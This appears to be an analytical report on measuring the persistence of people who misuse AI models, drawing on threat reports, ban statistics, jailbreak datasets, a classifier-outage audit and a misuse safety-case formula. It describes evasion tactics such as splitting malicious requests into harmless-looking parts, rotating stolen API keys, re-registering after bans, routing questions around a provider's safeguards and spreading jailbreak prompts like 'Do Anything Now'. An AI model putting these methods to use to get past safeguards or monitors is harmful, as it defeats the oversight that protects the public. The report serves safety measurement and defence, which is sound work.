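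Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The scoring itself may partly explain this, because lateral movement is among the activities the researchers weight most heavily. But it makes sense to worry more about someone who asks for help moving through a victim's network than about someone who asks for help writing malware they may never use.

The top score went to GTG-1002, an espionage group that Anthropic had reported on in November 2025. ("GTG" is short for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for actors who abuse AI.) The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source hacking tools and let it run large parts of the operation, including executing commands, examining the results and deciding what to do next. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Yet the group used 30 techniques, while dozens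 of medium-risk accounts each used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk actors are not always the loudest or most prolific. This is the study's most useful finding for anyone designing a monitor, because a system that ranked accounts by the variety of their techniques would have placed GTG-1002 among many less dangerous ones. But "prolific" here refers to the range and volume of techniques, and the study doesn't report how many requests GTG-1002 sent. An agent that runs a whole intrusion sends a great many, so the group may well have been among the heaviest users by number of requests.

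The distinction will matter more as automation spreads. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) opens by describing threat actors' move beyond basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents. When software sends the requests, the number of attempts depends more on the budget and the usage cap than on a person's patience.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so the change is in what people used Claude for. For example, finding the accounts on a victim's system became more common and developing tools became less common. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are becoming more numerous and moving towards riskier activity, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain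 part of the rise. The rise also doesn't establish that there are more attackers, because a share of selected accounts can go up while the number of attackers stays the same or falls.

### Accounts that don't match actors

Guru and colleagues use "account" and "actor" almost interchangeably, but Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 shows that the two can differ greatly. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

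The extreme cases involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it with Claude, and it does not offer Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

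That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, so each account would have looked like a light user. Counting by account gives 5,380 users with similar activity, even though one company was behind all of them. Moonshot's customers typed the requests and didn't know they were using Claude.

Other companies made many more requests per account. The table covers the cases for which Anthropic gives both the number of exchanges and the number of accounts.

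| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Zhipu | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Alibaba | Peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |

Activity per account varied by a factor of about 150, although all four companies were doing much the same thing. A limit of 100 requests per account per day would have caught Zhipu and Alibaba and missed the other two. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), attributes over 16 million exchanges to three companies using about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account, over an unstated period.

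The totals in the September report are the closest evidence of concentration among actors. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026. It attributes 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days, 3.4 million to Zhipu over 17 days and 400,000 to Xiaomi over 20 days. Alibaba's share of the sum is about 80%, but its count covers a much longer period than some of the others. If the May-to-July counts cover all three months, Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, or about 55% of the combined daily average. Either way, one of the five companies made more than half of the exchanges. The report also includes two more companies without totals, and most of these requests would have been harmless from an ordinary customer, so the figures shouldn't be generalized to other kinds of misuse.

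Smaller operations split their activity too. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake political news, partly to avoid detection. A program requested the material in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The person generated at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, an average of three to four per account.

In other cases, counting accounts overstates or hides the number of people doing harm. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones, but eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. Another account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A per-account count would treat all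 these customers as a single heavy user.

Some attackers use accounts stolen from other people. A French-speaking activist spent a month breaking into the systems of European political organisations using stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. A program switched between keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Such an account belongs to a paying customer and has a long harmless history. Banning it would cut off the customer, and the attacker would switch to another key.

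### Persistence and harm in the case reports

The September report gives a good example of what a persistent actor can do with a low success rate. A company that wanted Claude's private reasoning sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but a few worked, and the company then used those in a larger campaign. If only 0.1% of the requests had succeeded, about 12 techniques would have worked. The formulas with a fixed p leave out this kind of learning, which would have given the later requests a much higher success rate than the first 12,000.

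A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It stole API keys from one company, but all its attempts to reach the model failed.

Anthropic gives a success rate for very few real actors. One is an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts registered under 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's obviously malicious requests, but did less well when the developer divided the work into smaller requests that looked harmless. A 10% success rate would be terrible in a benchmark, but this one covers only one actor's direct requests, and there may have been only a handful of them.

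The biological cases are a warning against using volume as a measure of danger. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while working on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers protected its stronger models, so all of the exchanges took place on weaker ones, and the company estimates that they gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. By contrast, the reseller's customer who wrote the orthopoxvirus application used a much stronger model, Opus 5, and had a complete draft in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. (Anthropic says that the people in these cases are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.)

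The same mismatch appears when fraud is compared with surveillance. A Chinese company behind a network of fake dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, using over 4,700 invented personalities to talk to at least 25,000 people. One subscriber in Mali, probably a consultant, used Claude to design a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The dating company would rank far higher by usage, but the subscriber may have enabled more serious harm with a single subscription. The ban did not affect the surveillance platform, which was already finished and runs on local models.

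Anthropic chose these individual cases because they were unusual. They show that a low-volume account can do a great deal of harm, but we can't use them to estimate how often the heaviest users are also the most dangerous. The covariance in the earlier formula for the per-query rate depends on that frequency.

### What happens after a ban

The cases also include several actors who came back. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned all the accounts it could connect to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried its traffic. The operator regained access within days and was using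 new subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool it had in reserve. Anthropic assumes that the person behind the Bangladeshi news operation will try to return, and has built detection around the operation's habits instead of its accounts.

Individuals can also regain access after a ban, even without a network of resellers to help them. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the person who carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and that person later had a second account. The second account does not show that ChatGPT contributed to the attack.

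These cases show that k, the chance in the earlier formula that a ban keeps someone out, is below 1, but not how far below. A developer can ban again and report only the returning users it notices. When it misses one, the first ban appears to have worked.

Some actors don't need to return, because they use several developers' models at once. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group linked to China that used software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Another Chinese group tried to use a script that gets past CAPTCHAs and text-message checks to register premium accounts, then immediately cancels them. Google also describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits for them. This is one of the few published indications of how many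 prompts a named actor sent, but "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 90,000, and Google doesn't say how many accounts the group used. Google says it disables malicious Gemini accounts but doesn't give a total.

OpenAI similarly said, when announcing its February 2026 threat report, that threat actors seldom limit themselves to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Companies sometimes warn each other. For example, Anthropic found a political propaganda operation in Kenya after OpenAI sent it a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service.

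Because users move between developers, even a perfect record from one company would understate how persistent they are. Someone who makes 300 attempts at each of three companies would appear as three fairly active users. The attempts missing from a company's record may also be the worst ones. After the bans in May, the operator of the life-science platform changed it to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if any such question reached Claude. If the change worked, Anthropic's logs would show fewer harmful attempts from the platform's users, even though they were asking the same questions as before.

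### Millions of bans

Anthropic's count of banned accounts is much larger than any figure in the case reports. The company publishes the count every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |

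The latest count of banned accounts is nearly eight times the previous one. The total includes bans for breaking the terms of service and the regional rules, so it does not show how many dangerous people tried to use Claude. Each banned account adds one to the total, whether it belonged to GTG-1002 or to a student getting homework help from an unsupported country. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason, so there is no way to tell how much of the increase comes from more misuse, more users, better detection or more automatic registration of fake accounts.

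Breaking down bans by reason would be of limited help, because the formal reason may not show how worrying the use was. Anthropic banned two researchers who were using Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the formal reason for both bans was its policy on supported regions. The company was worried enough about the work to include it in a threat report, but these two bans would appear next to the student's in a table of reasons.

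We also don't know how many people are behind the 11.4 million accounts. About 2,100 networks the size of Moonshot's would make up the total, or every account could belong to a different person. The number of actors is presumably between a few thousand and 11.4 million, which is too wide a range to be useful.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 10.6% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The share of bans that were mistakes is probably below 10.6%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and probably above 0.4%, because some harmless users will have given up or opened another account. If so, between 42,000 and 1.2 million of the bans were wrong. To get the false positive rate for users, we would also need to know how many harmless users there are.

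Anthropic's total works out to about 63,000 bans a day, too many for investigators to study each one. Automated systems must therefore make most of the decisions, and the accounts that get a written history, like the 832 in the hacking study, are a tiny and unusual minority.

### Who ends up in a report

An actor has to pass two filters to appear in a threat report, and each selects for different people. The first is detection, which selects for the careless. Some of the Iranian propagandists in the September report hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Anthropic notes in the section on biology that openly stating a harmful purpose is often a sign of low sophistication. More capable actors can make each request look like ordinary research.

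The second filter is the choice of what to publish, which favours unusual cases. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel activity it has found, not as typical misuse. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue of techniques, which probably favours long or elaborate operations over someone who tried twice and gave up. So the high share of state-backed groups in the September report and the median of 16 techniques are poor guides to misuse as a whole.

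Reports of finding no misuse are just as hard to interpret. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Their stricter safeguards are probably part of the reason. Zhipu's staff, for example, gave up on using Fable for hacking tasks and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. But the report doesn't give the number of people who tried to misuse the strongest models or the chance that Anthropic would have noticed if one succeeded. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether very few people succeeded or those who did hid it very well.

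One search in the report comes closer to a proper count. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 separate research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had the potential for harmful use. The report gives the period and the group searched, so the search could be repeated and the results compared. It does not say how many people and messages were involved, or how many of the 35 efforts were worrying.

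Even if Anthropic published the number of harmful attempts by every account it banned, the counts would be a poor guide to how persistent people are, because bans limit how many attempts an account can make. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of leading to a ban and everyone keeps going until they are banned. The average account would make 20 attempts, and the 1% that lasted longest would make about 5.5% of the total, compared with 53% in the Pareto example. Only about one account in 28,000 would get past 200 attempts, so someone prepared to try 1,000 times would look the same as someone prepared to try 100,000 times. If either came back on a new account, they would look like two less persistent people.

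To draw a useful curve, a developer would have to link each person's accounts as far as it can, and count attempts over a fixed period for everyone it flagged, including those it never banned. It would also need to estimate how many attempts its monitors missed, which it could do by closely reading a random sample of ordinary traffic.

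## Studies that measure a whole population of users

After a mistake, Anthropic searched the traffic of one large group of people, including those who had done nothing suspicious. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the incident in its August 2026 Risk Report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it.

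A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so Anthropic had to check the raw transcripts. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent and look for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers ask for harmful things on purpose. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

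### Two bounds from one audit

Suppose the scan found no misuse because there was none. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound on the misuse rate of about 2 in 100 million if each exchange is a trial, or 6 in 100,000 if each person is. The per-person bound would still allow up to 6,000 people misusing the system among 100 million users.

The per-exchange bound is 2,660 times smaller than the per-person bound only because the average contractor had 2,660 exchanges. Both bounds allow about three cases in the audit, and their forecasts differ only for people who use the model more or less than the contractors did. For example, if 100 million members of the public have 100 exchanges each, the per-exchange bound allows about 230 harmful exchanges in total, while the per-person bound allows 6,000 people with harmful exchanges. The per-person bound makes more sense for biological weapons,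 because most people would never ask for such help however many messages they sent.

The per-exchange bound also assumes that exchanges by the same person are independent. If the correlation between them were only 0.01 and everyone had the same number of exchanges, the Beta model used earlier for testers would raise the bound about eightfold, to 2 in 10 million. The per-person bound avoids this problem because it counts each person once.

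Even the per-person bound is far too weak to rule out a few dangerous people. If ten people in every 100 million would try to get help with a biological weapon, a random group of 50,000 would include none of them 99.5% of the time, so the audit would almost certainly have found no cases. To lower the bound to ten in 100 million, Anthropic would have had to check 30 million people without finding a case.

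### How far the audit applies to the public

The public could have a higher rate of misuse than the contractors, who were not a random group, because the public includes people who come to a model specifically for harmful help. Outside vendors had hired and vetted the contractors, who were at work and had no obvious reason to think the classifiers were off. Many of their exchanges were presumably assigned tasks, although the vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

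According to The Next Web, vetting at many vendors was too weak to have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got hired, for example as a red-teamer.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the audit because a real attacker working as a red-teamer would have looked like a colleague doing the job properly. Even if all 30 transcripts that staff read were innocent, up to about 34 of the 378 could be bad (95% upper bound).

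The scan may also have missed people whose requests looked harmless. If it catches half of those who misuse the model, the per-person bound doubles to 12 in 100,000, and if it catches a tenth, the bound rises to 60 in 100,000. If Anthropic knows how many red-teaming transcripts sought dangerous biological help, it could estimate the catch rate from the share of those that the scan flagged, at least for attackers who write like red-teamers.

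Anthropic argues that a few missed conversations would matter little. As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises it, meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated use over weeks, which gives the scan many chances to detect the user. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi agrees that sustained use is riskier but doubts that a single conversation is safe, because an attacker may be stuck on only one step. This is similar to the disagreement about whether a bioterrorist needs hundreds of answers or a few very good ones. If a few are enough, what matters most is the catch rate for a single short conversation, which is likely to be where a scan is weakest.

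A second incident on the same platforms shows that a clean result for one kind of misuse is weak evidence about other kinds. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi would worry much more about distillation than about weapons. But these contractors were willing to break the rules and able to get around a technical barrier, and the scan for biological misuse was not designed to find them.

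Despite the clean result, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed.

### Jailbreaks on a free chat service

Outsiders can make similar counts from public collections of conversations. One of the largest is WildChat, described in *(InThe)WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues built it by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Between April and November 2023, they collected 652,139 conversations from 191,256 internet addresses. The service required no account, so they counted each address as a user. This count is approximate, because people in an office can share one address and one person can use several.

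Zhao and colleagues counted how often people used the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in the data, and from how many addresses. Their figures add up to 9,845 uses from at most 1,297 addresses, which is under 0.7% of all addresses in the data. The number of addresses is lower if some used more than one of the prompts, so the average was at least 7.6 uses per address. That is high for this service, where the average address sent 8.6 messages of any kind.

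People seem to have used a prompt more often if it worked. The prompt used from the most addresses, "Do Anything Now", succeeded 16% of the time, and people used it from 531 addresses, about four times per address. The prompt with the most total uses succeeded 62% of the time, and people used it from 211 addresses, more than 18 times per address.

These figures give a rough estimate of the covariance between volume and success, a term in the earlier formula for the per-query rate. If every address had the average success rate of the prompt it used, the mean success rate would be 44% over addresses and 52% over uses, so the covariance adds about eight percentage points. In the hijacking competition described earlier, it added nothing or lowered the rate.

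The likely reason is that people repeat what works. If so, many of the heavy users in WildChat found a working prompt online and kept using it, rather than failing hundreds of times before a success. Bans would then do little to stop them from getting a first answer.

Applying these numbers to serious harm would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the answer as toxic. About 89% of the user messages that one of the classifiers flagged as toxic were sexual, so most of the misuse they counted was probably people trying to get erotica. The users were also unusual. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset, says that the service mainly attracted developers and other people connected to IT, and that its anonymity may have affected what they wrote.

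According to the paper's abstract, most of the potentially unsafe use comes from people trying jailbreak prompts from the internet. The counts don't clearly support this, since the seven prompts account for at most 6% of the roughly 178,000 toxic user messages. The claim could still be true if less common jailbreak prompts, or later messages in the same conversations, account for enough of the rest.

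Larger collections do not necessarily reveal more about users. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) covers more than 2 million conversations, including those in WildChat, but it classifies conversations instead of people. It counts a jailbreak as successful when both the user's and the model's messages are toxic, and as unsuccessful when only the user's are, so a politely worded question about a pathogen would count as neither.

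The study also includes conversations from events at the hacker conference DEF CON. The researchers read a sample of these and of chats that people had chosen to share online, and found that most were not jailbreak attempts. Many contained general knowledge questions or simple tests of what the model could do. Counting every conversation as an attempt would greatly overstate the number of attempts, even among people who have come to break a model.

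Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR studied Anthropic's own traffic, with about 250,000 conversations in each analysis. The pilot was about ordinary use. A sample like this would also be poorly suited to measuring persistence, because a user with 1,000 of a provider's billion conversations would appear in it 0.25 times on average.

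### The people who write the jailbreaks

If many users copy their jailbreaks from others, the number of people who write and spread jailbreaks matters too. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. At least 803 accounts had posted one, and 632 of those accounts (79%) did so only once.

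Twenty-eight accounts, 3.5% of the total, kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They posted nine each on average, and the most prolific posted 36 over 250 days, moving on to newer models as they came out. Together they posted around 250 prompts, or roughly 18% of all the jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues selected these accounts for how long they continued, so the 28 accounts with the most prompts may have had a somewhat larger share.

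This concentration is fairly mild, but the number of prompts someone posts is a poor measure of influence, because one effective prompt can have more effect than dozens that nobody copies. In this data, 39 accounts posted the earliest and most widespread family of "Do Anything Now" prompts. On WildChat alone, 531 addresses used a prompt with that name.

Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts and found that a few groups spread much further than the rest. Over 90% of the 131 groups had fewer than nine prompts, and an average of two accounts posted the prompts in each of these groups over 42 days. In the 11 larger groups, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people share and adapt a prompt once it has proved effective, while most others soon disappear.

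Data from public posts probably leave out some of the most skilled people. Some Discord posters asked others not to spread their prompts to public sites, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. People who never post would not appear in the data.

These findings all describe 2023, when five of the prompts worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those success rates don't indicate how often jailbreaks work on current models. The pattern of many one-time posters and a few persistent ones may well have lasted longer, but stronger safeguards could have changed it by discouraging casual users or by making working jailbreaks too valuable to share.

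### What paired rates reveal

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of mental distress among ChatGPT users, both per user and per message. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (the first section gives the figures for psychosis and emotional attachment). These estimates concern distress rather than misuse, but per-user and per-message rates of misuse can be compared in the same way.

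Two such rates are enough to calculate how many flagged messages a flagged user sends on average:

flagged messages per flagged user = (message rate ÷ user rate) × average messages per user

If the average user sends 25 messages a week, the formula gives (0.05 ÷ 0.15) × 25, or about eight messages. But the message rate includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so some of those messages come from people whom the user rate leaves out. Using the user rate's narrower definition for both would give eight or fewer.

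A developer could publish the same pair of rates for harmful attempts without revealing anything about individuals. This would be more informative than a per-query rate alone, but it would give only the average number of flagged messages per flagged user. An average of eight could mean that every flagged user sent eight, or that 99% sent one and the remaining 1% sent about 700 each. The risks in these two cases are very different when users can be banned or can make repeated attempts. Readers could tell the cases apart if the developer also published the share of flagged messages sent by the most active 1% of flagged users.

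### Concentration on other platforms

Researchers have measured this kind of concentration much better on social media. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) linked 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 0.1% of these people shared nearly 80% of the links to fake news sources. That is about 16 people, so a few more or fewer heavy sharers in the sample could have changed the result considerably.

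Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 664,391 voters, in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*. They found that 2,107 people, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. These accounts did not seem automated, and appear to have belonged to ordinary people who retweeted persistently by hand.

The table sets these results beside the two cases that come closest to AI misuse.

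| Activity | People or accounts counted | Most active group | Their share of the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing fake news, 2016 | 16,442 voters on Twitter | 0.1% | nearly 80% |
| Sharing fake news, 2020 | 664,391 voters on Twitter | 0.3% | 80% |
| Posting jailbreaks, 2023 | 803 accounts that posted at least one | 3.5% | roughly 18% |
| Trying to hijack AI agents for prizes | 464 participants | 11% | about 88% |

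The Twitter figures look far more extreme partly because they include everyone who shared no fake news, while the other two rows count only people who took part. If 0.3% of a chatbot's users ever attempted something harmful and each tried once, the top 0.3% of users would make 100% of the attempts, even though none of them persisted. Similarly, at most 0.7% of addresses in WildChat account for every use of the seven jailbreak prompts, because the rest never used them. So a top share among all users mostly shows that the behaviour is rare. To estimate how many attempts a persistent attacker makes, researchers need the top share among users who made at least one attempt.

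The Twitter studies do support the weaker conclusion that a small group of people can produce most of an unwanted activity without software or an organisation behind them. Their method is also worth copying, because linking accounts to voter records let the researchers count people instead of accounts.

The Twitter findings don't show what share of harmful attempts on an AI model comes from its heaviest users, let alone what share of the harm. A user can send a model a thousand harmful requests and get nothing, whereas sharing a false story succeeds every time. Twitter also usually allowed misleading articles, so most supersharers could continue for months. An AI provider would ban many persistent users early, so its records would show attempts much less concentrated among a few users than Twitter's, even if its users were just as determined.

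## Risk models and safety cases that count actors

Even with a complete record of harmful attempts, a developer estimating future harm would also need to know how many people are trying, how long they will keep going and how much damage a success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these quantities in one formula. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, a hypothetical developer has to show that safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse of its AI assistant below a set threshold.

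In the paper, an "attempt" means a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in a particular way, which could involve hundreds of queries. The word "project" below refers to such an attempt. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

### The formula, term by term

The expected damage per year is

risk = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

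Here a is the expected number of projects per year, and D is the expected damage from each one that succeeds. The function f_T(t) is the probability density of the time people invest in a project, so the area under it between 100 and 200 days is the share of projects that get that much time. The function p(t) is the chance that a project succeeds if someone invests time t in it. The integral averages this chance over all projects, so the risk is the number of projects, times their average chance of success, times the damage per success.

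The developer calculates the risk with three versions of p(t). The first, p_none(t), applies if nobody has the AI assistant. The second, p_pre(t), applies if people have a version without safeguards that answers every request, and the third, p_post(t), applies if they have the version with safeguards. The uplift from releasing the assistant with safeguards is the risk calculated with p_post(t) minus the risk calculated with p_none(t).

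To get p_post from p_pre, the developer estimates how much time the safeguards cost. Let Q be the number of harmful requests per day that a novice would make to the unprotected assistant, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those r requests. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Someone who has r answers has made the same progress with either version, but has spent E(r) more days if they used the protected one. In this model, safeguards delay success but never make it impossible, so they prevent harm only when people stop before succeeding.

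That makes the most patient people especially important, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 projects a year. With an unprotected assistant, a project's chance of success grows with the square of the time invested and reaches 1% after 100 days. Without AI, the chance is a ninth as high for the same time invested. A novice makes three requests a day. One safeguard adds half a day to each request. Another takes 60 days to get past once, after which every request works, as with a universal jailbreak that the developer never fixes.

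| Time invested | Projects | No AI | Unprotected AI | Half a day lost per request | 60 days lost once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.014% | 0.01% |
| 100 days | 18 | 0.11% | 1% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 300 days | 2 | 1% | 9% | 1.44% | 5.76% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.048 | 0.432 | 0.069 | 0.152 |

(In the last column, the 30-day projects end before anyone gets past the safeguard, so they have the same chance as without AI.)

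A 100-day project loses 60 days under either safeguard, so the two would score the same in a 100-day test. A 300-day project loses 180 days under the first safeguard but only 60 under the second. If each success caused 10,000 deaths, the uplift would be about 210 expected deaths a year with the first safeguard and 1,040 with the second. With the second safeguard, two projects out of 100 account for about three-quarters of the expected successes.

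### One effort curve per tester

The developer measures E(r) with a red team. Its members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests written by experts on the threat, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). Each member's results give a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given amount of time. Members choose the order of the requests, so they can start with the easiest, which real attackers often couldn't do.

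Averaging these curves too early would hide the most capable people. Suppose half the red team needs 10 days to get past the safeguards and the other half needs 310. If attackers are like the testers, half of all 100-day projects get through with 90 days left, but going by the average of 160 days, none would. Clymer and colleagues therefore combine the curves into a distribution and extrapolate that.

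They also require the red team to be more competent, on average, than novices who would misuse the assistant. The developer hires contractors for their skill at getting past safeguards, pays bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. This helps, but the best attacker could still be better than the best tester. If one novice in 100 is better than anyone on the red team, none of the curves describes that person.

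The developer measures the delay from bans separately. If testers kept losing their accounts, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. For example, if a tester works for ten days and triggers six bans, and getting a new account takes five days, the curve shows 40 days. Some methods, such as using a stolen identity, are illegal for testers to try, so experts have to estimate how long those would take.

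In the earlier formula for bans, some banned people never came back. Here a ban only delays people, which is the more cautious assumption as long as the estimated delay is not too long.

The developer in the example updates its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. During the test, it also updates them whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests, which is the most that experts judge a novice could use in a day. Otherwise, a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list in an afternoon. Frequent updates also make a safeguard more like the first one in the table, because an attacker has to work for access repeatedly rather than once.

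### Measurements and expert guesses

Most of the inputs come from the judgement of experts.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Projects per year, a | Expert guess |
| Damage per success, D | Expert guess |
| Time people invest, f_T(t) | Expert guess |
| Chance of success without AI, p_none(t) | Expert guess |
| Chance with unprotected AI, p_pre(t) | Expert guess informed by tests of the model's capabilities |
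| Requests per day, Q | Expert guess informed by the same tests |
| Time lost to safeguards, E(r) | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to each ban | Measured by the second red team, with guesses for illegal methods |

Errors in these guesses multiply, so if a, D and the average chance of success could each be ten times too high or too low, the estimated risk could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model.

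The developer can be more confident about how much its safeguards reduce the risk, because a and D cancel out of that comparison. In the example, the first safeguard reduces expected successes by 84%, from 0.432 to 0.069, and the percentage is the same whether there are 100 projects a year or 10. The second safeguard reduces expected successes by 65%, but this figure depends heavily on the guess about how long people persist.

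### When one project carries half the risk

Time is only one reason why projects differ in their chance of success. Suppose that of 100 projects a year, 90 have a 0.01% chance, nine have a 1% chance and one has a 10% chance.

| Projects | Chance each | Expected successes | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.01% | 0.009 | 4.5% |
| 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 50% |

A developer that stopped the first 90 projects could truthfully report that it had prevented 90% of them, but this would reduce the risk by less than 5%, while stopping only the last project would halve it.

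An expert who studied 20 of the 100 projects at random would have an 80% chance of missing the last one. An expert who missed it would, on average, estimate the risk at half its true value.

The formula can include such a project, because p(t) is an average over everyone who invests time t. But E(r) then has to be accurate for those same people. If those who persist for 300 days are also better than most at getting past safeguards, a curve based on the whole red team overstates how much the safeguards slow them down. D has a similar problem, because the formula uses one average for every success. If the most capable people also choose the most destructive weapons, the last project accounts for more than half of the expected damage.

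### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious enough. Some assumptions are harder to make cautious than others.

The model counts only projects with budgets up to $30,000, so if the one dangerous project in the example had a budget of $50,000, the model would leave out half the risk. The safety case covers this with a separate claim, backed by expert judgement, that the assistant can't add much risk except by helping novices along the route studied. That claim may be reasonable for a known weapon that a well-funded team could make without AI. It is less convincing if AI also makes the work much faster for people who already have money or training.

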